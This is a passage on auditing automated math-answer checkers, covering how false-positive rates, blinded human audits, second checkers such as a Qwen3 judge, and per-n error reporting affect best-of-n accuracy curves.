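For example, suppose the checker accepts 75 percent of the selected responses, and auditors find that 96 of 100 accepted responses and 20 of 100 rejected ones are correct. True accuracy is then about 77 percent. Only 4 percent of the accepted responses are wrong, but the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts, is 13 percent because only about 23 percent of all the responses are wrong. An audit of this size adds a standard error of about 1.8 points at each n, so it can reveal a large distortion of the curve but not one of a point or two.

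Auditors shouldn't know which n a response came from, just as Rao and colleagues' reviewers didn't know the number of attempts. Language models are currently a poor substitute for human auditors. In most groups, Rao and colleagues' two model judges found less than half as many false positives as the mathematicians did, although the judges' figures rose in the same order. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two open models on 453 solutions, none detected flawed reasoning reliably.

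A second checker is most useful if it works differently from the first and shares no training with the proxy. Hong and colleagues paired Math-Verify with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that saw the reference answer. On VerifyBench, the Qwen model rejected 6 of 549 correct responses but accepted 58 of 549 wrong ones. Both checkers would accept a wrong response about 0.3 percent of the time if their errors were independent, and 2.7 percent of the time if their errors overlapped as much as possible.

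For VerifyRM's training data, the team kept only the responses on which the two checkers agreed. Doing the same for a gold curve would be risky, because the share of disagreements may change with n, and the remaining responses would then not be comparable across values of n. People can instead grade the disagreements and a random sample of the cases where the checkers agree.

Papers should report false-positive and false-negative rates separately for each n audited, because overall accuracy doesn't distinguish them. If Math-Verify's two error rates were swapped, its accuracy on VerifyBench would stay the same. But for a model that is correct 20 percent of the time, the model's measured accuracy would be 15 percent with the actual rates and 49 percent with the swapped ones.
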